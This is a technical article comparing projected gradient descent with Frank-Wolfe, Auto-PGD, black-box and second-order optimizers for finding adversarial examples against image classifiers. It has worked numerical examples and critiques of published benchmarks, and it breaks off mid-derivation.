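# Alternatives to projected gradient descent for finding adversarial examples

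## What does an attack optimizer do, and why is PGD the standard?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. If each pixel in a photograph of a cat is made slightly lighter or darker, a person still sees a cat, but an image classifier may label it a truck. Researchers have studied this effect since at least 2013. They generate such images to measure how badly a classifier can fail, and also to use as training data, which is called adversarial training.

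Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem, and most researchers solve it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest, and pulls it back whenever it strays too far from the original. Many other optimizers exist, and a new one is most interesting if it finds errors that PGD misses, but it may only find the same errors sooner or with smaller changes to the image.

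### The search around one image

Every attack assumes a threat model, which specifies what changes to an image are allowed and what the attacker can see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

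Write the image as a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. The classifier turns x into one score per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and answers with the class that has the highest score. Let y be the correct class. The attacker then looks for

max L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every pixel in [0, 1].

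This is called the inner maximization because adversarial training places it inside a minimization over the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse, and ε is the budget.

The choice of distance for measuring ‖x′ − x‖ determines the shape of the search region. Under the L∞ distance, only the largest change to any single pixel counts, so the region is a cube. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance and gives a ball. L1 adds up the absolute changes, which favours large changes to a few pixels. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255 as the standard L∞ budget and 0.5 as the standard L2 budget, and uses 12 for L1.

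Most attacks use one of two losses, cross-entropy or the margin loss. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. This probability is e^(z_y) divided by the sum of e^(z_i) over all classes, where z_i is the logit for class i. The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, max z_i − z_y over i ≠ y, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) set out seven candidate objectives, including a version of the margin loss, which researchers now call the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

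Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, so an attack returns the best point it finds. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack, is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. A better search can only lower it, which is why the choice of optimizer matters.

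### The PGD update

PGD repeats two operations. It takes a step uphill on the loss, then projects the result back to the nearest allowed image:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · s(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. P is the projection, α is the step size, and s turns the gradient into a step that suits the budget. If the loss were linear, the best move inside an L∞ cube would shift every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its derivative's sign, so s is the sign function for L∞. Inside an L2 ball, the best move would follow the gradient, so s divides the gradient by its length. Inside an L1 ball, it would change only the pixel with the largest derivative, but this is too slow, so attackers spread the step over the few pixels with the largest derivatives.

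A two-pixel image shows the mechanics. Let the original be (0.60, 0.40), with an L∞ budget of 0.10 and a classifier that knows two classes. Write u and v for the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the margin loss around the image is

m(u, v) = −0.08 + u + 0.4v − 10v².

At the original, m is −0.08, so the classifier is right. The gradient there is (1, 0.4), and both signs are positive. (With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + eᵐ), which rises and falls with m and so has the same signs.)

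Using the whole budget in one step, α = 0.10, moves the image to (0.70, 0.50). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this single full step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), based on the hypothesis that neural networks are nearly linear in their inputs. It fails in this example because m is still negative, at −0.08 + 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.04.

With α = 0.06, PGD's first step reaches (0.66, 0.46), where m is −0.032. The gradient there is (1, −0.8). Its second component has changed sign because the second pixel has gone past its peak. The second step goes to (0.72, 0.40). The first pixel is now 0.12 from its starting value, which is over the budget, so the projection clips it to 0.70. At (0.70, 0.40) the margin is −0.08 + 0.10 = 0.02, and the classifier is wrong. PGD found an error in the same cube where FGSM found none because it recomputed the gradient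 after the first step.

In practice, attackers start PGD from a random point in the region and repeat it several times, keeping the worst result for each image. Carlini and colleagues note that the older Basic Iterative Method is nearly identical but lacks the random start. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical current setup of 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts.

### A universal first-order adversary?

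PGD owes much of its standing to Aleksander Madry and four co-authors, who in 2018 called it a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order adversary uses only the loss and its gradient. They conjectured that no first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a model trained to withstand PGD would withstand all first-order attacks.

They supported this with an observation rather than a proof. As Durgule summarises it, PGD runs from many random starting points kept ending at similarly high losses. This is decent evidence that PGD's result does not depend on a lucky start. It is weaker evidence about other algorithms, because every run used PGD, and Madry's group conceded that there might be much better maxima that first-order methods cannot easily find.

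The conjecture is also narrower than its name suggests. It doesn't cover attackers with other information, such as second derivatives or the layout of the regions where a network is exactly linear. The runs explored only small balls around images, so they provide no evidence about search regions of other shapes. They also maximized only one loss, cross-entropy, and a point where it is nearly maximal isn't necessarily one the classifier gets wrong.

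*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) concluded that, in practice, using an iterative optimizer matters far more than which one is used. The choice still makes some difference. Using only gradients, the attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) found more errors than a strong form of PGD on 63 of 64 models, though mostly by small margins. This result would contradict the conjecture if the conjecture did not include the words "much higher".

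### Four ways to miss an error

PGD can fail on an image even though an adversarial example lies within the budget. The causes are different, and so are the cures.

**Uninformative gradients.** Gradient masking means that a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can cause this. A non-differentiable operation or numerical instability makes the gradient missing or wrong, randomness inside the classifier makes each gradient a noisy sample, and a very long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode. They found such effects in seven of nine defenses from one 2018 conference, and broke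 six completely and one partially. They did so by repairing the gradient and then running ordinary gradient descent, without needing an exotic optimizer. For instance, they averaged the gradient over the randomness or replaced the problematic operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

**Poor local maxima.** Even a correct gradient can lead PGD to a poor local maximum of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) whose training had penalised large logits. PGD with default settings, 40 small steps from one start, left 70.6% robust accuracy. Larger steps and 200 iterations lowered this to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 random restarts lowered it to 5.0%. The robust accuracy of one of their adversarially trained models also fell, from 92.7% after a single tuned run to 88.0% after 10,000 restarts. Random starts that give similar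 results on average can therefore still differ on particular images. PGD itself found all these extra errors, so beating a single run with default settings is weak evidence that another attack is better than PGD.

**Cross-entropy can fall when a model's answer becomes wrong.** Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. It classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.48 and one of the others 0.50, so it misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73. Maximizing cross-entropy would therefore select the first point, even though only the second fools the model. Durgule saw a related effect in small networks that classify pictures of clothing, where average loss curves during PGD looked much alike for adversarially trained models with substantially different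 robust accuracies.

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. If the logits are very large, p_y rounds to 1 and the computed gradient is zero. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a published CIFAR-10 model. The gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, made PGD work again. The margin loss avoids the rounding problem but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

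The allowed region is the ball around the image intersected with the box of valid pixel values. Earlier versions of PGD for L1 mishandled this constraint by projecting onto the ball first and then clipping to the box. Suppose the pixels are (0.95, 0.50), the L1 budget is 0.30, and the proposed change is (0.30, 0.20). Projecting onto the ball shrinks the change to (0.20, 0.10). Clipping then cuts the first entry to 0.05, because no pixel can exceed 1, so the total change is 0.15, half the budget. The correct projection onto the intersection is (0.05, 0.20), a total of 0.25. Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut never gives a larger change than the exact projection and often gives a smaller one, which keeps the attack from reaching part of the region. The exact projection takes essentially the same amount of computation, and it improved nearly every L1 attack they tried.

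### Auto-PGD, the modern baseline

Standard PGD keeps the step size α fixed, and the best value varies from model to model. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses the step size automatically, so the attacker sets only the number of iterations.

APGD first computes an ordinary PGD step and calls the result zₖ₊₁. It then blends in some of the previous movement, which is the momentum term:

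xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. Under an L∞ budget this is enough to move any pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the early iterations search widely. APGD can halve the step size at fixed checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-iteration run. It does so if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

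On 43 models built to resist L∞ attacks, APGD with cross-entropy did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the strongest fixed-step version. With the DLR loss, the figures were 48.53% and 50.47%. These gains are modest, and APGD did worse mainly on models with masked gradients.

AutoAttack, an ensemble from the same paper, combines four attacks: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, the minimum-distance attack FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack. It succeeds if any of the four finds an error. AutoAttack and APGD are both still commonly used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) generates its training examples with APGD.

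### Gradients from outputs alone

A black-box attacker can still climb the loss by estimating its slope from function values. Changing one pixel at a time would take two queries per pixel, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, instead used a method from 1992, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all pixels at once. Draw a random vector r whose entries are +1 or −1, choose a small distance h, and compute

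g = [ L(x + h·r) − L(x − h·r) ] / (2h) · r.

That takes two queries, whatever the size of the image. In the two-pixel example, with h = 0.01, the direction (1, 1) gives the estimate (1.4, 1.4), and (1, −1) gives (0.6, −0.6). Each estimate is poor on its own, but their average is the true gradient, (1.0, 0.4). In high dimensions the average needs many directions before it settles, and therefore many queries. Unlike an exact gradient, the estimate measures the loss at a finite distance from the image, which can help where the exact gradient is useless.

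### More errors, smaller changes or fewer steps

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sorts attacks into two groups by their goal. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD and APGD look for the highest loss within a given budget ε, and are scored by their success rate at that ε. Minimum-distance attacks such as FAB look for the smallest change that produces an error, and are usually scored by the mean or median size of that change. Carlini and Wagner's attack is also a minimum-distance attack. It minimizes the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty for failing to fool the model. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if c is too large, it always succeeds but makes larger changes than necessary.

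An attack can improve the median perturbation size without lowering robust accuracy, or the reverse. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), reducing the change needed for some image from 0.040 to 0.033 may improve the median, but the image still counts as robust. A smaller reduction, from 0.033 to 0.030, produces a new error. Croce and Hein point out that two attacks with similar robust accuracy may succeed on different images, so an attack that is weaker than PGD overall can still find errors that PGD missed. These errors are visible only when the attacks are compared image by image.

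An attack that reaches PGD's final robust accuracy in a tenth of the steps finds no more errors than PGD, but it saves computation. This matters a great deal in adversarial training, where the search runs again for every batch of images. The number of steps is a poor measure of computation, though, because some attacks use one forward and one backward pass through the model per iteration, while others add restarts or tune their own settings as they run. Two attacks with 100 iterations each may differ several times over in the computation they use, so Cinà and colleagues count every forward and backward pass.

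## What do Frank-Wolfe attacks gain over PGD?

The Frank-Wolfe method, or conditional gradient method, dates from 1956. It solves the same kind of constrained problem as PGD without projection. Advocates of Frank-Wolfe attacks expect them to change the image less and to need less computation per step. Under an L1 budget, the method alters only a few pixels. Whether it also finds errors that PGD misses depends heavily on which version of PGD it is compared with.

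### The Frank-Wolfe step

Unlike PGD, Frank-Wolfe never leaves the allowed set. At each step it treats the loss as linear, using the gradient at the current point, and looks for the point of the whole allowed set where this linear loss is highest. A routine called the linear minimization oracle (LMO) supplies that point. (The routine minimizes, so an attacker who wants a high loss gives it the negative gradient.) The attack then moves a fraction γ of the way to the LMO's answer vₖ:

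xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + γ (vₖ − xₖ)

The new point lies on the straight line between two points of the set. The set is convex, so it contains the whole line.

For the usual budgets the LMO has a closed form. With g as the gradient of the loss, the best changes to the original image are:

| Budget | Best change under a linear loss | For g = (1, 0.4) and ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.10, 0.10) |
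| L2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.093, 0.037) |
| L1 | ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, on the pixel with the largest derivative only | (0.10, 0) |

These are the directions that PGD takes its steps from, so the two methods are close relatives. Write δ for the total change so far. Under an L∞ budget, and leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the updates are

Frank-Wolfe: δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γ) δₖ + γε · sign(g)

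PGD: δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign(g) )

If α = γε, Frank-Wolfe and PGD add the same amount to the perturbation at each step. Frank-Wolfe first shrinks the existing perturbation a little, while PGD clips whatever exceeds ε. With γ = 1, a single Frank-Wolfe step is FGSM.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, Frank-Wolfe with γ = 0.5 produces a total change of (0.05, 0.05) after one step, (0.075, −0.025) after two, and (0.0875, 0.0375) after three. The margin loss goes from −0.035 to −0.021 to +0.008, so the classifier errs after the third step. PGD needed only two steps, but it changed the first pixel by 0.10, compared with 0.0875 for Frank-Wolfe.

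### Why the changes come out smaller

The first pixel in that example shows the general pattern. As long as the sign of its derivative stays the same, each step closes a share γ of the remaining distance to the limit, so after t steps the pixel has changed by

ε (1 − (1 − γ)ᵗ).

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this is 0.005 after one step, 0.020 after five, 0.033 after ten and 0.048 after thirty. No pixel can have moved further, and the L∞ size of the change reaches this value if even one pixel's gradient sign stays the same throughout. The reported change will therefore be small when a Frank-Wolfe attack stops at its first success after a few steps.

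Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, tested a Frank-Wolfe attack with momentum. They compared it with PGD on an undefended Inception V3 classifier, using 250 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The attacks were targeted, meaning that they had to produce one particular wrong class. Both succeeded on every image, but PGD's average change was 0.049, almost the full budget, while Frank-Wolfe's was 0.019.

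The step sizes explain most of this difference. Frank-Wolfe used γ = 0.1 and needed 4.8 steps on average, for which the formula gives 0.0198. PGD used steps of 0.03, so it could reach the limit on its second step, and it needed 8.7 steps on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shrinking term in the Frank-Wolfe update, but this term explains only part of it. Five PGD steps of 0.005, the length of Frank-Wolfe's first step, could change a pixel by at most 0.025, compared with 0.020 for five Frank-Wolfe steps. The smallest PGD step they tried was twice as long, at 0.01.

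Their MNIST experiment fits this explanation. The tuned γ was 0.5, so Frank-Wolfe approached the limit of 0.3 much faster, and its advantage nearly disappeared, with an average change of 0.256 against PGD's 0.277. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, ran Frank-Wolfe for 20 steps on standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and found changes close to the L∞ limit for both.

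The saving in steps similarly comes almost entirely from momentum. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, plain PGD took 8.7 steps, PGD with momentum took 5.0, and Frank-Wolfe took 4.8. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change would in any case use a minimum-distance attack such as FAB or Carlini and Wagner's, but the white-box comparison included no such attacks.

PGD succeeded on every image in these white-box tests, so Frank-Wolfe attacks could not have found errors that PGD missed. They found the same errors at smaller distances and in fewer steps.

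### The Frank-Wolfe gap and its guarantee

At the edge of the allowed set the gradient need not be zero even at a maximum, so its length is no guide to whether the search has finished. The Frank-Wolfe gap is a better measure:

G(x) = max ⟨∇L(x), v − x⟩ over all v in the allowed set.

This gap is the largest rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for any move within the set. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at stationary points, where no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. The LMO already returns the best v, so computing the gap takes only one extra inner product.

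In the two-pixel example, PGD stopped at a change of (0.10, 0), where the gradient of the margin loss is (1, 0.4). The first pixel is at its limit, but the second could still rise by 0.10, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. At the true maximum, (0.10, 0.02), the gradient is (1, 0) and the gap is zero.

Chen and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks at a rate of O(1/√T) over T steps. The argument is short if one leaves out momentum. Assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, and let D be the largest Euclidean distance between two points of the set. A step of size γ then raises the loss by at least γG(x) − γ²MD²/2. All T steps together cannot raise it by more than h, the difference between the maximum and the starting loss. Adding up the steps and choosing the best constant γ shows that the smallest gap along the way is at most

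√( 2MD²h / T ).

Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many steps. With momentum β, Chen and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of (3 − β)/(1 − β) under the square root. For their setting of β = 0.9, this factor is 21, which makes the guaranteed gap about 4.6 times larger. In practice, however, momentum speeds up the attack.

The smoothness assumption is doubtful. Chen and colleagues concede that it does not hold for neural networks in general, but cite evidence that batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, makes the loss smoother. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point. In *Conditional Gradient Methods*, a monograph on this family of algorithms, Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022) point out that for nonconvex problems the gap is a local property, unrelated to the distance from the global optimum.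 Since the gap is also zero at a poor local maximum, the theorem gives no reason to expect Frank-Wolfe to escape the maxima where PGD gets stuck.

### Where skipping the projection saves work

Projection onto the common budgets takes very little computation compared with a pass through the network, since it only clips each pixel under L∞ or rescales one vector under L2. Avoiding projection saves more when the set has a more complicated shape. Braun and colleagues give the example of the nuclear norm, which treats an image channel as a matrix and adds up its singular values. Projecting onto a nuclear-norm ball requires the full singular value decomposition, but the LMO needs only the top pair of singular vectors. The saving is similar for budgets based on the Wasserstein distance, which a later section covers.

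*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) introduces an attack that limits the nuclear norm of the perturbation. Each step mixes in a rank-one matrix, and the result looks like a blur. The paper reports that on ImageNet this attack brought an adversarially trained model's accuracy close to zero with half the L2 change that PGD made. However, the attack searched a different set of changes from PGD's, so the result is stronger evidence about the threat model than about the optimizer.

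### More successes with a limited number of queries

Chen and colleagues also built a black-box version, which estimates the gradient from pairs of outputs along 25 random directions per step. They compared it with NES-PGD, which runs PGD on gradients estimated by natural evolution strategies, and with Bandit, an attack that reuses information from earlier gradient estimates. Each attack could make at most 50,000 queries per image.

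| Attack | ImageNet success | Mean queries | MNIST success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe (Gaussian directions) | 98.4% | 15,099 | 99.9% | 1,144 |
| NES-PGD | 88.0% | 26,303 | 96.8% | 5,349 |
| Bandit | 72.0% | 27,173 | 86.1% | 8,689 |

In the black-box ImageNet test, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 246 of the 250 images and NES-PGD on 220, so Frank-Wolfe found errors on at least 26 images where NES-PGD failed. NES-PGD missed these errors because it ran out of queries. In the white-box ImageNet test with the same ε, PGD succeeded on all 250 images, so an attacker with access to the gradients would have found the errors with ordinary PGD.

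It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the Frank-Wolfe update. Chen and colleagues note that their estimator and the one in NES-PGD have nearly the same formula, and both attacks used 25 directions per step, but other settings differed. Frank-Wolfe used strong momentum, which averages out the noise in successive estimates, while the settings listed for NES-PGD include no momentum. Frank-Wolfe also measured the loss at points ten times as far from the image, and its first step on ImageNet covered 0.04 of the 0.05 budget, compared with 0.005 for NES-PGD. Isolating the effect of the update rule would require running PGD with the same momentum and step schedule.

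### Sparse changes and a weak baseline under L1

Frank-Wolfe is most distinctive under an L1 budget, where its perturbations are sparse. At each step, the linear minimization oracle puts the entire budget on one pixel value (one colour channel of one pixel), so t steps from the original image change at most t values. *SAIF* (2022) notes that Chen and colleagues' L∞ attack lacks this sparsity, and uses Frank-Wolfe to optimize a sparse mask together with the perturbation.

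*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) compares plain Frank-Wolfe, a momentum variant and an away-step variant with PGD under L1. A Frank-Wolfe solution is a weighted average of the points that the LMO has returned. The plain method can only add weight to new points, so a bad early choice fades slowly and the search tends to zigzag. An away step takes weight directly off the worst point. The paper also describes a pairwise variant, which moves weight from the worst point to the best new one, but the accuracy tables omit it.

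A ResNet-56, a convolutional network, had 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With an L1 budget of 64/255 and ten steps, plain Frank-Wolfe reduced accuracy to 92.08%, the variant with away steps to 92.10%, the variant with momentum to 92.13%, and PGD only to 94.19%. The Frank-Wolfe attacks changed two or three values per image on average. They performed almost equally well, and all of them seem to find errors that PGD missed in about 2% of the test images.

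However, Korotkova and Katrutsa's PGD hardly works as an attack. Going from one step to ten lowered accuracy by just 0.07 points. On a logistic regression model for MNIST with an L1 budget of 0.5, three PGD steps lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 92.63%, while one Frank-Wolfe step lowered it to 87.22%. Logistic regression has linear logits, and with a linear loss the best L1 attack puts the whole budget ε on the most sensitive pixel. This raises the loss by ε times the largest derivative, whereas spreading the budget evenly raises it by only ε times the average size of the derivatives. Their PGD spread the CIFAR-10 budget over 2,957 of 3,072 values on average. Standard L1 versions of PGD avoid this problem by changing only the most sensitive pixels.

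Other parts of the comparison need care too:

- The budgets are tiny. They run from 8/255 to 64/255, or about 0.03 to 0.25, while the usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12.
- The FGSM results, which look far stronger (20.9% accuracy on ResNet-56), use an L∞ ball. At ε = 64/255 this allows a total change of up to 771, about 3,000 times the L1 budget in the same column.
- For the vision transformer, a different type of network with 97.28% unattacked accuracy, the ten-step Frank-Wolfe row repeats the ResNet-56 row in all four accuracies and in the number of changed values. This looks like a copying error. The five-step attack left 97.21%, and the ten-step attack with momentum 97.22%. Korotkova and Katrutsa nevertheless cite the repeated row as evidence that plain Frank-Wolfe does best on this model.

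Frank-Wolfe's reported speed advantage on ResNet-56, a factor of about 100, probably comes from the implementation rather than the algorithm. FGSM and a single Frank-Wolfe step each need one gradient, and FGSM needs no L1 projection, yet FGSM took 154 milliseconds per image and the Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3. On the much larger transformer, where running the network takes most of the time, ten steps of PGD took 4.0 seconds and ten steps of Frank-Wolfe with momentum took 3.9.

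### L1-APGD, the missing baseline

A fair test would have used L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2021. Their analysis starts from a flaw in the one-pixel LMO, which ignores the limits on pixel values. Suppose three pixels have the values (0.9, 0.4, 0.5), the gradient is (3, 2, 1) and the L1 budget is 0.5. The plain LMO would raise the first pixel to 1.4. Clipping it to 1.0 leaves a change of 0.1, with 0.4 of the budget unused. The best step within both the L1 ball and the pixel range moves the most sensitive pixel as far as it can go, then the next, until the budget runs out. The resulting change of (0.1, 0.4, 0) raises a linear loss by 1.1 instead of 0.3.

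With a budget of 12 the flaw is severe. No single value can change by more than 1, so an attack that changes one value per step cannot use the whole budget in ten steps. Croce and Hein calculated that for a random image the best linear step changes more than 2ε values on average, which is more than 24 here.

L1-APGD keeps PGD's projection but makes it exact, and it adapts how many values each step changes. It starts by updating 20% of all values, then regularly resets the count to two thirds of the number of values that differ between its best point so far and the original. The step size starts at ε and shrinks once this count settles. A stronger version of the attack spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest in the ball of radius ε.

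Croce and Hein tested L1-APGD on 12 CIFAR-10 models with an L1 budget of 12 and 100 steps. On 11 of them, it gave lower robust accuracy than every other white-box attack tested; the exception was a model with heavy gradient masking. On one model trained to resist L2 changes, L1-APGD reduced robust accuracy to 37.1%. SLIDE, an older form of L1 PGD that always updates the same number of values, reduced it to 48.8%, or to 41.5% with ten random restarts. Since two versions of L1 PGD can differ by more than 11 points, Frank-Wolfe's two-point lead over one weak version is poor evidence that it beats PGD in general.

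L1-APGD misses errors as well. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran it on an undefended vision transformer for ImageNet with an L1 budget of 20, and it succeeded on 63.5% of 800 images. When they also forbade any single value to change by more than 32/255, its success rate rose to 78.75%. Every change that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one, so the first run had missed errors on at least 122 images. On a ResNet-50, they found a difference of only 4 points, or 2 when they kept the best of five runs. In these cases the attack did better when it had to spread its changes out. Frank-Wolfe's one-pixel steps are as concentrated as possible, and Korotkova and Katrutsa used small budgets, so it is unclear how well those steps would work here.

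### Frank-Wolfe in adversarial training

To save computation, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used Frank-Wolfe to decide how many attack steps each stage of adversarial training needs.

Their method relies on the fact that a Frank-Wolfe perturbation under L∞ is a weighted average of the gradient signs at each step. If no sign ever changes, every pixel ends at its limit and the perturbation has the maximum L2 length, ε√d. When signs change, the steps partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. With two equally weighted steps, a pixel whose sign flips returns to zero, so the perturbation has 95% of the maximum length if 10% of the pixels flip and 84% if 30% flip.

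Short Frank-Wolfe perturbations are a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM, the perturbation length dropped together with the robust accuracy. Two Frank-Wolfe steps were enough to detect the problem, even though they fooled the model on only 16% of images. PGD can't be used to detect overfitting this way because large steps push its perturbations to the maximum length on any model.

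Their training algorithm measures this length at the start of each pass through the data, then halves the number of attack steps if the perturbations are long or adds two if they are short. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the resulting model had 45.09% robust accuracy against AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training. Training with ten-step PGD gave 45.38% but took 49.8 minutes. Much of this saving doesn't require Frank-Wolfe, since two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes. On CIFAR-100, two-step PGD was slightly ahead, with 21.99% against 21.64% in about the same time.

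## Does second-order information make attacks stronger?

PGD and Frank-Wolfe both treat the loss as linear around the current point. A second-order attack also uses the loss's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. In other fields, optimizers that use curvature often need far fewer steps than gradient descent, and attackers have tried them since 2013. Most of these attacks either did worse than gradient attacks or only saved steps. One broke a model that PGD could rarely fool, but this was probably because it averaged gradients over noise rather than because it used curvature.

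### The L-BFGS attack

One of the first attacks on deep image classifiers already used approximate second-order information. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier answer with a chosen wrong class t. They minimized

c‖r‖ + f(x + r, t), with every pixel of x + r in [0, 1],

where f is a loss that is small when the classifier answers t. This is a minimum-distance attack, and its only hard constraint is the range of valid pixel values. Here c weights the size of the change, not the penalty as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

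Szegedy's group searched for adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. As Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) recount in *LP-BFGS Attack*, Carlini and Wagner later used Adam instead, a first-order optimizer with momentum. They also changed the loss and used a change of variables to remove the pixel constraint. Because they made all three changes together, the greater strength of their attack doesn't show which optimizer is better.

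### Newton, quasi-Newton and trust-region steps

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current point and H the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

q(δ) = L + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

**Newton's method** moves to the point where the gradient of q is zero, δ = −H⁻¹g. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the margin loss has a slope of 0.4 and a second derivative of −20 in the second pixel, so Newton's method would change this pixel by 0.4/20 = 0.02. This is the best value, which PGD's first step overshot by moving to 0.06.

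**Quasi-Newton methods** estimate the curvature from gradients at successive points. If the last step was s and the gradient changed by y, they choose a matrix B that satisfies the secant equation, Bs = y. In the example, PGD's first step moved the second pixel by 0.06 and its slope went from 0.4 to −0.8. The secant estimate is −1.2/0.06 = −20, so the gradients PGD had already computed were enough to locate the peak. BFGS updates a full matrix this way. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, stores only the last few pairs of s and y.

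**Trust-region methods** maximize q within a ball of radius r, where they trust the approximation. The best step satisfies

(λI − H) δ = g,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is at least the largest eigenvalue of H, chosen so that δ has length r. (An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.) When r is small, λ is large and the step follows the gradient.

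The full Hessian is too large for most images. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it would take 144 gigabytes. Most methods need only the product of H with some vector v, however, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [ ∇L(x + ηv) − ∇L(x) ] / η,

where η is a small distance. An attack that already has the gradient at x needs just one more gradient for each product.

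### Why the Newton step points the wrong way

For the most common kind of classifier, the Hessian has a simple form. The hidden units of a ReLU network output either zero or their input, so the network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the logits are z = Wx + b for a fixed matrix W and vector b. (A later section covers attacks that search these linear regions one by one.) In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

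L = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_i).

Its first derivatives with respect to the logits are p − e_y, where p lists the class probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its second derivatives are diag(p) − ppᵀ. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to the pixels are

g = Wᵀ(p − e_y) and H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

To see which way the loss bends, take any direction v and let a = Wv be the rates at which the logits change along it. Then

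vᵀHv = Σ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)².

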